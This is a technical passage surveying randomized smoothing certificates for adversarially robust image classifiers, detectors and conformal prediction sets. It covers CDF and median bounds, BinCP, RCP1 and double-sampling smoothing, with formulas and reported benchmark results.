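Kumar and colleagues plotted confidence scores against standard certified radii for real networks, too, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models at $\sigma=0.25$, and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had a low score and a large radius, while some CIFAR-10 images had a high score and a small radius.

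### Average score and margin

The certificate applies to any bounded quantity that the network outputs on a noisy copy. Kumar and colleagues use it for the top class's score and for its margin, which is that score minus the highest score of any other class. The margin lies between $-1$ and 1, so the staircase starts at $-1$ instead of 0:

$$\hat m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;-1+\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-s_{j-1})\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right),\qquad s_0=-1,$$

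where $\hat m$ is the mean margin and $p_j$ is now the probability that the margin is at least $s_j$.

A positive mean margin guarantees the prediction because the average of the highest rival score is at least as large as the average score of any single rival. The top class therefore leads each rival, on average, by at least the mean margin.

For certifying the label, the margin is always at least as good as the average score. The other classes' scores sum to $1-h$, so the highest is at most $1-h$ and the margin is at least $2h-1$ on every copy. With corresponding thresholds, the margin certificate at zero is therefore at least as large as the average-score certificate at 1/2, and the two are identical when there are only two classes.

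With more classes, the difference can be substantial. Suppose on every noisy copy the top class scores 0.4 and six other classes score 0.1 each. The top class's average score is below 1/2, so it gives no certificate. The margin is always 0.3, so the exact radius from the margin is infinite, while 100,000 samples with the DKW band give a radius of $1.77\sigma$.

The margin still loses information when different rivals lead on different copies. Suppose the top class always scores 0.45. On each copy, one of three rivals scores 0.5 and the other two score 0.025, and each rival leads equally often. The margin is $-0.05$ on every copy, so the margin certificate fails, although the top class leads every rival by 0.27 on average. Applying the CDF bound separately to the difference between the top class and each rival would give an exact radius of $1.68\sigma$. The finite-sample version would have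 to divide $\alpha$ among the rivals.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificates on networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50, 100,000 samples per image and $\alpha=0.001$. The thresholds divided the sampled scores into groups of equal size. For the baseline, they bounded the mean score with Hoeffding's inequality.

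They plotted certified accuracy against the radius for several confidence levels. They give no table of values, but describe the improvement as significant, for instance at radius 0.25 with $\sigma=0.25$. Certifying a positive margin gave slightly higher certified accuracy than certifying an average score above 1/2, as expected from the inequality between them.

Most of the CDF certificate's gain over the baseline comes from its tighter worst case, rather than from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality in the baseline. Kumar and colleagues tested this by repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison with the sample mean in place of its lower bound, which is the best any estimate of the mean could do. The baseline still mostly stayed below the CDF certificate, even though the CDF certificate allowed for its own sampling error.

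These experiments compare two certificates for the same score-smoothed classifier, so they do not show that averaging scores certifies more images than voting. Averaging with the DKW band cannot do so at large radii. Even if every copy scores 1, the lower bound of 0.9938 limits the radius to $2.50\sigma$, or 0.63 at $\sigma=0.25$, whereas the vote certificate reaches 0.95 at that noise level.

### Guarantees on calibration

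Certified confidence can also be used to bound a model's calibration under attack. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) found attacks that ruin calibration without changing any predicted label. Their strongest attack on an unsmoothed ImageNet network raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points.

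Their defense combines a vote certificate for each label with Kumar and colleagues' bounds on each confidence. The CDF theorem also gives an upper bound, for which the worst-case score rises in steps along the direction of the perturbation. An attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of correct predictions and raising that of incorrect ones. Using the lower bound for correct predictions and the upper bound for incorrect ones therefore gives a formula for the worst Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness.

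The corresponding bound on the calibration gap is only approximate, because its worst case depends on how the predictions fall into confidence bins and the numerical solver may miss the maximum. Emde and colleagues used the CDF certificate, which they call "significantly tighter" than the one based on the mean. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, they estimated a worst-case gap of 56.4 percentage points after ordinary adversarial training and 47.1 after training against calibration attacks. Even the smaller gap leaves little practical assurance at that radius. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) applies the CDF lower bound to 100 attacked CIFAR-100 images and suggests it as a safeguard that requires no special defense.

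### Quantiles and median smoothing

The mean is a poor summary when the outputs have a wide or unknown range. This is a problem for object detectors, which output the coordinates of a box around each object. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead smooths each coordinate by taking its median over the noise.

Let $\xi_u(x)$ be the $u$-quantile of the outputs around $x$, so that a fraction $u$ of them lies below it. For every perturbation of length at most $R$,

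$$\xi_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\xi_{1/2}(x+\delta)\;\le\;\xi_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x).$$

The proof needs the Neyman-Pearson argument at only one threshold. For the upper bound, this threshold is the higher quantile. An output is at or below it with probability at least $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ around $x$. This probability is therefore at least 1/2 around $x+\delta$, so the new median cannot be above the threshold.

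Chiang and colleagues certify a radius of 0.36 with $\sigma=0.25$. For any perturbation within that radius, the median stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the original outputs. If the middle 85% of a detector's outputs for the edge of a box lie within a few pixels of each other, the certified interval is a few pixels wide. The bound on the mean depends instead on the full range of possible outputs. For a coordinate between 0 and 1,000 with a mean of 500, the certified interval is 75 to 925, however closely the outputs agree, and if the range is infinite, there is no finite bound.

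Quantiles therefore tighten the worst case for a median-smoothed output, but not for the mean. With two classes, the median confidence score gives the same prediction as a majority vote, since it exceeds 1/2 when more than half of the copies do. In the flat example, 100,000 samples certify a median score of at least 0.55 up to $3.81\sigma$. In the other example, the median stays at 0.9 up to an exact radius of $1.28\sigma$ and may then drop straight to 0.4. A median can guarantee high confidence over a considerable distance, but it does not benefit from low scores on the wrong answers.

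To estimate a quantile, the certifier sorts the sampled outputs and picks a position far enough out to cover the true quantile with the required confidence. It can calculate this position because the number of samples below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution. With the 2,000 samples and 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues use, the interval widens to roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles.

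A detector's list of boxes can change in length and order from one noisy copy to the next, so it is hard to know which coordinates to compare. Chiang and colleagues remove much of the noise from each copy before detection, then group the boxes by location and class and sort them within each group. A box is certified if its label cannot change and its overlap with the true box stays above a threshold for every combination of extreme coordinates.

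The method was tested on the 5,000 test images of COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes. The metric was average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. The original YOLOv3 detector scored 48.7%, and smoothing reduced this to about 32%. The certified score was about 4% when boxes were grouped and 1.2% when they were not.

An attack on the smoothed detector within the certified radius lowered recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that the bound is probably quite loose. The attack estimated its gradients from just five noisy samples, and a stronger attack might lower recall further. Part of the looseness comes from certifying each coordinate separately, because a single perturbation may not be able to move every coordinate to its limit.

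### Variance in the estimate and in the worst case

The variance of the scores can enter a certificate in two places. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use it to estimate the mean score more accurately. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance $S$ instead, and its error margin for $n$ samples is

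$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

For the flat score, $S$ is zero, and with 100,000 samples the margin falls from 0.0059 to 0.0002. The radius from the mean rises from $0.111\sigma$ to $0.125\sigma$, just under its exact value of $0.126\sigma$. It cannot rise further, because the worst case is still the flat boundary. The radius increases more for confident networks. If every copy scores 1, the finite-sample radius increases from $2.52\sigma$ to $3.57\sigma$, which is still below the $3.81\sigma$ that unanimous votes would give.

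Delattre and colleagues also adapt the scores to each input. They use a small first batch to choose which of several functions converts the network's raw outputs into scores, and to set the temperature, which makes the scores sharper or flatter. Sharper scores give the top class a larger lead but also have higher variance. The certificate is then computed from a fresh batch.

The baseline is a strong system by Carlini and colleagues, which removes the noise with a diffusion model, classifies the result and counts votes. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 29.9% to 32.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6% to 53.9% on ImageNet. At radius 1.5 on ImageNet, it did not change. These gains reflect both the better estimate and the choice of scores, so they do not show how much the variance itself contributes. The guarantee also assumes that the scoring function stays fixed, but the procedure could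 choose a different one for a perturbed input.

In a separate experiment, Delattre and colleagues do tighten the worst case, but by using a known limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, this limit alone certified 27.2% of images, smoothing alone 28.2%, and a bound combining them 39.1%.

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, put the variance into the worst case itself. Let $w$ be the ratio of shifted to original density. The mean score after the shift is $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,h]$, and the change from the original mean $\mu$ equals the covariance of $w$ and $h$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this covariance is no larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. If $v$ is the variance of the scores, the prediction is therefore safe when

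$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]<1+\frac{(\mu-\tfrac12)^2}{v}.$$

For Gaussian noise the left side is $e^{R^2/\sigma^2}$, which gives

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{(\mu-\tfrac12)^2}{v}\right)}.$$

When the variance is zero, the exact radius is infinite, which is correct for the flat score. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is $1.36\sigma$, between the $1.04\sigma$ from the mean alone and the $2.12\sigma$ from the whole distribution.

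The formula can also give a smaller radius than the standard certificate, because it reduces the density ratio to a single number, as f-divergence certificates do. For example, if the scores are always 0 or 1, their variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the formula gives the chi-squared divergence radius, which is smaller than the standard one.

Schuchardt and colleagues accept the loss in exchange for speed. They certify discrete data such as graphs, using noise that flips some features more often than others. For such noise, earlier methods take time exponential in the number of different flip probabilities, while the variance-based certificate takes time linear in the number of features. They note that the theorem generalizes to continuous data, but their experiments on such data use existing certificates.

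## Score distributions in robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%. It uses a calibration set of labeled inputs held out from training and records the score of each input's true label, for example the classifier's confidence in it. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest recorded score, and the prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores at least this much. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability 10%. This holds for any classifier, but a worse one produces larger sets.

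Coverage is an average over inputs. This makes it a weaker guarantee than a certified radius, which applies to each input separately.

### Restoring coverage under attack

An attacker can break the guarantee by perturbing the new input until its true label scores below the threshold. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network, and coverage fell almost to zero at very small perturbations.

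Smoothing lets the certifier bound how far any perturbation of length up to $r$ can move a label's average score. The certifier can use this bound in two ways, both of which keep coverage at or above the target. It can raise every label's score on the received input to the highest value that score could have had on the clean input, which requires a bound for every label of every new input. Or it can lower each calibration score to the lowest value an attack could produce and take the threshold from the lowered scores, which requires bounds only for the true labels of the calibration inputs.

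A loose bound preserves coverage but lets more wrong labels into the prediction set. Average set size therefore measures how good a bound is.

### The mean and the CDF

In 2021, Asaf Gendler and co-authors introduced a method that uses only the mean score. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, replaced that method's bound with the CDF bound of Kumar and colleagues and called the result CDF-aware sets (CAS). Both methods use the same smoothed score, so with exact statistics and fine enough thresholds, the CDF bound can make the sets smaller but not larger.

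The CAS experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per input and 100 to 150 calibration inputs. They covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Cora-ML, a graph dataset for node classification. CAS gave smaller prediction sets than the mean-based method at every radius and coverage level tested, and its advantage grew with the radius.

Most of these comparisons ignored sampling error, because the mean-based method had ignored it. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that ignoring it makes the mean-based method's guarantee invalid in practice. With a correction for sampling error, the mean-based sets on CIFAR-10 grew to nearly all ten classes at large radii, while the CAS sets stayed small.

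Yan and colleagues kept the mean but transformed the scores before averaging them. They ranked each score against those of a separate tuning set and passed the rank through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later reproduced the method with a sigmoid so steep that almost every score becomes 0 or 1. The mean is then nearly the share of noisy copies that score above a threshold.

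### One threshold and one certificate

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, binarized conformal prediction (BinCP), uses such a share directly:

1. Fix a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The image experiments use 0.6.
2. For each calibration input, find the highest score that the true label reaches on at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies.
3. Choose the threshold $t$ from these values as in ordinary conformal prediction. With 99 inputs and a target of 90%, it is the tenth-lowest.
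4. If there is no attacker, the prediction set contains every label that reaches $t$ on at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies.
5. To protect against perturbations of length up to $r$, keep $t$ and lower the required share to

$$p_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

For $p=0.6$ and $r=\sigma/2$, the required share falls to 0.40. One can also fix $t$ and calibrate $p$, which is equivalent when the score distributions are continuous.

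Step 5 needs only one certificate because reaching $t$ is a yes-or-no outcome, like a vote. The share after an attack is therefore at least $p_r$, which depends on $p$, $r$ and $\sigma$, but not on the input, the label or the network. CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration input because two inputs with the same mean score can have different score distributions, and so different worst cases.

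Zargarbashi and Bojchevski contrast their single certificate with earlier methods that certify every point. CAS does certify every point, but Gendler's original method also needs only one adjustment. An attack can lower $\Phi^{-1}$ of any mean score by at most $r/\sigma$, so shifting the threshold once is enough.

Like median smoothing, BinCP accepts scores without a fixed range, and it can use any certificate for yes-or-no outcomes. One such certificate, for $\ell_1$ perturbations and a form of uniform noise, computes the shares exactly, so it needs no correction for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, BinCP gave much smaller sets with this certificate than with Gaussian noise.

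### Correcting for sampling error

With $m$ noisy copies per input, step 2 finds a score that the true label reaches on a share $p$ of the sampled copies. The true share may be lower, so BinCP replaces $p$ with the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $pm$ successes out of $m$. This is valid even though the same samples determine the score. For continuous scores, the true share above a sampled value with a given rank follows exactly the Beta distribution that gives the Clopper-Pearson bound.

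For a new input, BinCP computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each label's share and includes the label in the prediction set if the bound is at least the lowered $p_r$. With $n$ calibration inputs and $k$ classes, it allows each bound a failure probability of $\alpha/(n+k)$. To compensate for possible failures, it calibrates for a coverage $\alpha$ higher than the target.

Dividing $\alpha$ among all $k$ classes is more cautious than necessary. Coverage concerns only the true label, which does not depend on the noise, so only that label's upper bound has to hold, and $\alpha/(n+1)$ per bound would be enough. CAS also divides part of its failure probability among all classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this noticeably widens the confidence bounds.

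### Reported set sizes

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared BinCP with CAS on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with noise. Their standard setup has 2,000 noisy copies per input and 100 to 250 calibration inputs. The average set sizes on CIFAR-10, when the network was trained and smoothed at the same noise level, were:

| $\sigma$ | Radius | CAS, 90% coverage | BinCP, 90% coverage | CAS, 95% coverage | BinCP, 95% coverage |
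|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 4.85 | 3.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 9.29 | 5.32 |

BinCP's advantage is modest at small radii and large where CAS approaches all ten classes.

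Both methods return every class at $\sigma=0.25$ and radius 0.75. BinCP does so because $p=0.6$ makes the required share only about 0.2% at this radius, and 2,000 samples are too few to show that a label reaches $t$ less often than that. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 200 calibration inputs, even a label that never reaches $t$ in those samples gets an upper bound of 0.5%. Choosing $p=0.9$ would raise the required share to about 3%, above that bound, although it would also lower $t$.

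On ImageNet with 2,000 copies, CAS returned all 1,000 labels at 90% coverage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore compared the methods at 85%, where BinCP again had smaller sets. On CIFAR-10, the CAS sets grew sharply with fewer than 2,000 copies, while BinCP's sets stayed small with about 150.

BinCP also gave smaller sets on CIFAR-10 than the mean-based method did with Yan and colleagues' transformed scores. That comparison used about 380 labeled images, 200 of them to tune the transformation. Yan and colleagues had used 5,250, so the smaller number may have put their method at a disadvantage.

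### Why keeping less can give smaller sets

A small example shows how sampling error can reverse the order of the methods. Suppose that the true label of every calibration input scores 0.5 on every noisy copy, and that a wrong label of the new input scores 0.2 on every copy. Let $r=\sigma$ and $\alpha=0.01$, with 200 calibration inputs and ten classes. The wrong label enters the set if its value, including any sampling margin, is at least the required value:

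| Method | Copies per input | Required value | Wrong label's value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | exact | 0.16 | 0.20 | yes |
| CAS | exact | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |
| CAS | 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.21 | no |
| CAS | 150 | 0.22 | 0.33 | yes |
| BinCP | exact | 23% of copies | 0% | no |
| BinCP | 2,000 | 20% of copies | 0.5% | no |
| BinCP | 150 | 12% of copies | 6.4% | no |

CAS estimates the calibration scores with the DKW band. With 150 copies, the band allows 19% of them to score 0 instead of 0.5, and the attack then increases this share. CAS must also add a margin of 0.13 to the wrong label's mean score. BinCP estimates only one share per label, so it can use the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound.

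Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared such margins on simulated scores. For high thresholds, Clopper-Pearson had a smaller error with 100 samples than the Bernstein bound on the mean did with 250. The errors are in different quantities, a share and a mean score, so this comparison alone does not determine which method gives smaller sets.

The scale of the scores also matters, especially when there are many classes. With 2,000 copies and 1,000 classes, CAS gives a label that scores 0 on every copy an upper bound of about 0.015. A network with little confidence in the true labels of its hardest images can have a calibration threshold of 0.01, in which case all 1,000 labels enter the set. BinCP would set $t$ near 0.01 and count how many copies reach it. At $r=\sigma/2$ the required share would be about 36%. A label that never reaches $t$ has an upper bound of about 0.6%, so it would stay out of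 the set.

With enough samples, the CDF can regain the advantage. If the wrong label instead scores 0.5 on 30% of the copies and 0 on the rest, BinCP includes it at any sample size, since 30% exceeds the required 23%. CAS excludes it both with exact statistics and with 2,000 copies, because the label's mean score is only 0.15. The two methods rank labels by different quantities, so neither always produces smaller sets when the statistics are exact.

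As the number of copies increased, the sets from CAS, which uses the CDF, became closer in size to BinCP's on all three datasets, but not clearly smaller than BinCP's. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski left out the correction for sampling error on ImageNet, the two methods gave similar sets. Restoring the correction enlarged the CAS sets greatly and the BinCP sets only slightly, so most of BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes from more accurate estimation.

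### One noisy copy per input

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the new input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter coverage target. It does not estimate any statistic of the individual input.

Whether the prediction set contains the true label is a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the noise, so the smoothing bound applies to its probability. RCP1 calibrates for 96.3% coverage to keep 90% under attack at $r=\sigma/2$. Coverage varies across inputs, but the lower bound is a convex function of coverage, so average coverage under attack is at least the bound computed from the average.

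RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. With a large ImageNet model that removes noise before classifying, RCP1 processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while using 128 copies of each image took almost six hours. The paper does not claim an advantage over BinCP when samples are plentiful. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues applied the same idea to proxy certificates, which limit the rate of wrong approvals only on average over inputs.

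RCP1's sets vary more from one noise draw to the next. Its coverage under attack is an average over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage guarantee. Large radii also require many calibration inputs. At $r=2\sigma$, keeping 90% coverage means calibrating for 99.95%, which takes more than 1,900 inputs. With fewer, the set has to include every label. At the same ratio of radius to noise, BinCP's sets in the table average 3.48 labels with at most 250 calibration inputs.

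## Double sampling with a second noise distribution

The certificates so far use only noisy copies drawn from the smoothing distribution $P$. Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS), by Li and colleagues, also measures $q_A$, the top class's probability under an additional distribution $Q$. Only $P$ defines the smoothed classifier, so DSRS affects the certified radius but not the prediction.

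For the same reason, the certifier can safely choose a different $Q$ for every input, whereas an attacker could exploit a $P$ that depended on the input.

### Errors at different noise lengths

$p_A$ averages over both the direction and the length of the noise vector. A base classifier that errs equally often at every length can therefore have the same $p_A$ as one that is always right on short noise and mostly wrong on long noise. Measuring $q_A$ under a distribution with shorter noise distinguishes the two classifiers.

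Some real networks resemble the second kind. Li and colleagues examined an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.5$. They took 100 test images, kept the 89 that the network classified correctly without noise, and tried 1,000 random noise vectors at each of many lengths. For most images, the network was almost always correct when the noise vector was shorter than a certain length and almost always wrong when it was longer.

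This pattern limits an attacker because a perturbation is small compared with the noise. ImageNet noise at $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 194, so a perturbation of length 1 changes that length by at most about 0.5%. The attacker can therefore move few noisy copies from short noise lengths, where the network is right, to long ones, where it is wrong.

A simplified example shows how much this can add to the radius. Suppose half the noise vectors have length $0.8\,\sigma\sqrt d$ and the other half $1.17\,\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Their mean squared length is the same as for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that $d$ is so large that a perturbation barely changes these lengths. Along the direction of the perturbation, the short noise behaves like Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.8\sigma$, and the long noise like Gaussian noise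 with standard deviation $1.17\sigma$.

Let $Q$ contain only the short noise. The top class's share on short noise is then $q_A$. Since $p_A$ is the average of the two halves, its share on long noise must be $2p_A-q_A$. The worst case within each half is the flat boundary of the standard certificate, so a perturbation of length $r$ can lower the top class's probability to

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_A)-\frac{r}{0.8\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(2p_A-q_A)-\frac{r}{1.17\sigma}\right).$$

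This equals 1/2 when the two arguments of $\Phi$ add up to zero, which gives the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q_A)+\Phi^{-1}(2p_A-q_A)}{1/0.8+1/1.17}.$$

The three base classifiers below all have $p_A=0.6$. The finite-sample columns compare 100,000 votes under $P$ with 50,000 votes under each distribution, at the same overall confidence of 99.9%.

| Right on short noise ($q_A$) | Right on long noise | $p_A$ alone, exact | $p_A$ and $q_A$, exact | $p_A$ alone, sampled | $p_A$ and $q_A$, sampled |
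|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $0.24\sigma$ | $0.24\sigma$ | $0.23\sigma$ | $0.22\sigma$ |
| 90% | 30% | $0.24\sigma$ | $0.36\sigma$ | $0.23\sigma$ | $0.33\sigma$ |
| 100% | 20% | $0.24\sigma$ | infinite | $0.23\sigma$ | $1.29\sigma$ |

In the first row, $q_A$ adds nothing, because the worst classifier for $p_A=0.6$ is also right on 60% of each half. The finite-sample radius falls slightly because the certifier used half of its votes to estimate $q_A$. The second measurement helps only if the error rate depends on the length of the noise. It can depend in either direction, so a classifier that was right on 30% of the short noise and 90% of the long noise would also get $0.36\sigma$.

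In the last row, the short noise alone keeps the top class at 50% after any shift, and the long noise adds a little more. The exact radius is infinite only because the example ignores changes in length. Even with 50,000 unanimous votes, about 0.015% of the short-noise copies could go to another class. If those copies lie in the worst place, the radius is $1.29\sigma$, more than five times the radius from $p_A$ alone.

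### Generalized Gaussian noise

In high dimensions, the length of an ordinary Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. Its standard deviation is only about $0.71\sigma$, which is 1.3% of the length for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for ImageNet. A network's error rate is unlikely to change much over such a narrow range.

Li and colleagues therefore smooth with generalized Gaussian noise, a family that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. The density of a noise vector $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

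$$\|\varepsilon\|^{-2k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2}{2\sigma'^2}\right),\qquad \sigma'=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-2k}},$$

where $k$ is a whole number below $d/2$. Setting $k=0$ gives the standard Gaussian. The factor $\|\varepsilon\|^{-2k}$ favors short vectors, and $\sigma'$ compensates so that the mean squared length stays at $\sigma^2d$.

One can draw this noise by choosing a direction uniformly at random and then a length. The length is distributed like the length of a Gaussian vector in $d-2k$ dimensions, scaled up to the right average size. A smaller $d-2k$ makes the length more variable. Li and colleagues set $d-2k$ to 24 for MNIST, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, so the standard deviation of the length is about 14%, 20% and 25% of $\sigma\sqrt d$, respectively.

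If a network makes no errors on noise below a suitable length, the certified radius with this family can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. However, because the family has a wider range of lengths, the standard certificate gives a smaller radius than with Gaussian noise for the same $p_A$. In the two-length example, $p_A=0.6$ gives $0.24\sigma$ instead of $0.25\sigma$.

### Two choices of Q

The first choice of $Q$ is $P$ truncated to exclude noise vectors longer than a cutoff $T$. The second is generalized Gaussian noise with the same $k$ as $P$ but a different variance. In the experiments, $Q$ has $\sigma=0.2$, 0.4 or 0.8 when $P$ has $\sigma=0.25$, 0.5 or 1, respectively.

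Both choices in effect weight the votes under $P$ according to the length of the noise vector. Truncation gives equal weight to all vectors in the ball and none to the rest. A smaller variance reduces the weight gradually as the length increases. For CIFAR-10, a vector at 80% of the length $\sigma\sqrt d$ has a weight of 1.7, one at 100% has a weight of 0.5, and one at 120% has a weight of about 0.1.

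To choose the cutoff, Li and colleagues first compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ from the votes under $P$. They then set $T$ so that the ball contains a share

$$c=\max\{0.2-0.08\ln(1-\underline{p_A}),\;0.5\}$$

of the noise from $P$. The ball contains half of the noise for $\underline{p_A}$ up to about 0.976, and 75% at 0.999. They fitted this rule to 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A gradient-based search for the best cutoff performed about as well but took longer.

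A certifier that fixed $T$ in advance could estimate $q_A$ without a second batch of votes by recording the length of each noise vector, because the vectors from $P$ that are shorter than $T$ already follow the truncated distribution. A second batch lets the certifier choose $T$ after seeing the first, and it gives more votes inside the ball.

On networks trained with noise at $\sigma=1$, the two choices gave these certified accuracies at radius 2.0:

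| Dataset | $p_A$ alone | With truncated $Q$ | With different-variance $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% | 30.9% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% | 18.3% |

Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell more steeply with noise length for the ImageNet network than for the other two. They conjecture that truncation works better when accuracy falls sharply, and a different variance when it falls gradually. This is plausible, because a ball can separate the right answers from the wrong ones only if the network switches between them at a definite noise length. But the ImageNet result is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the difference at radius 2.0 is four of 1,000 test images, and the different-variance $Q$ was ahead at five of the twelve radii tested. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the different-variance $Q$ did at least as well at every radius.

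### The certification algorithm

For one input, DSRS proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 50,000 noisy copies from $P$ and compute a confidence interval for $p_A$.
2. Choose $Q$, draw 50,000 noisy copies from it, and compute a confidence interval for $q_A$. Each interval fails with probability at most 0.0005, so both hold with 99.9% confidence.
3. Search for the largest certifiable radius by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.
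4. For each candidate radius $r$, find the pair $(p_A,q_A)$ within the two intervals that gives the lowest guarantee.
5. Find the multipliers $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_Q$ whose threshold set has exactly these probabilities under $P$ and $Q$.
6. Compute the probability of the threshold set under $P$ shifted by $r$, and accept $r$ if it exceeds 1/2 after allowing for numerical error.

The last four steps do not query the network. At $\sigma=0.5$, they take 3 to 11 seconds per image, while sampling takes about 200 seconds for an ImageNet image.

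The intervals form a rectangle of possible values for $p_A$ and $q_A$, and the certificate has to hold for every pair in it. Taking the lower end of both intervals is not always safe. In the two-length example with $p_A=0.6$ and $q_A$ near 0.3, increasing $q_A$ brings the error rates on short and long noise closer together, so the upper end of the interval for $q_A$ gives a smaller radius than the lower end.

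Let $C(p_A,q_A)$ be the lowest possible top-class probability after a perturbation of length $r$. $C$ is convex because averaging the worst classifiers for two pairs gives a candidate for the average pair. Li and colleagues also prove that the value of $q_A$ that minimizes $C$ never decreases as $p_A$ increases, and that the same holds with $p_A$ and $q_A$ exchanged. These properties let the algorithm find the worst pair without evaluating $C$ over the rectangle.

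It starts with $p_A$ at its lower bound and ignores the second measurement. The worst classifier is then the one from the standard Neyman-Pearson argument, and $q^*$ denotes its top-class probability under $Q$. There are three cases:

- If $q^*$ lies inside the interval for $q_A$, the worst pair is $(\underline{p_A},q^*)$. The second measurement has not ruled out the standard worst case, so there is no gain.
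- If $q^*$ lies above the interval, the worst pair combines $\underline{p_A}$ with the upper end of the interval for $q_A$.
- If $q^*$ lies below the interval, the worst $q_A$ is the lower end of its interval. The algorithm then finds the $p_A$ that would be worst for this $q_A$, or the nearest value within the interval for $p_A$.

The second measurement is therefore useful only if its interval excludes $q^*$. More votes narrow the interval, but they don't help if the true $q_A$ equals $q^*$.

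**The two multipliers.** A general search for two multipliers would have to vary both at once, but truncation makes the problem easier. Inside the ball, the density of $Q$ is $p(z)/c$, and outside it is zero. The threshold set $p_\delta<\lambda_Pp+\lambda_Qq$ therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{inside: } p_\delta(z)<\left(\lambda_P+\frac{\lambda_Q}{c}\right)p(z),\qquad \text{outside: } p_\delta(z)<\lambda_P\,p(z).$$

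$q_A$ depends only on the inside threshold, $\lambda_P+\lambda_Q/c$. The probability that the noise falls outside the ball and the base classifier returns the top class is $p_A-c\,q_A$, which depends only on $\lambda_P$. Both probabilities increase with their thresholds, so the algorithm can find the inside threshold with one binary search and $\lambda_P$ with another, then compute $\lambda_Q$ from the two results.

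When $Q$ has a different variance, the ratio of the two densities changes continuously with the noise length. Both multipliers therefore affect both measurements, and the algorithm has to search for them jointly. Li and colleagues prove that at most one pair of multipliers fits in this case, because the density ratio either always rises or always falls as the length grows.

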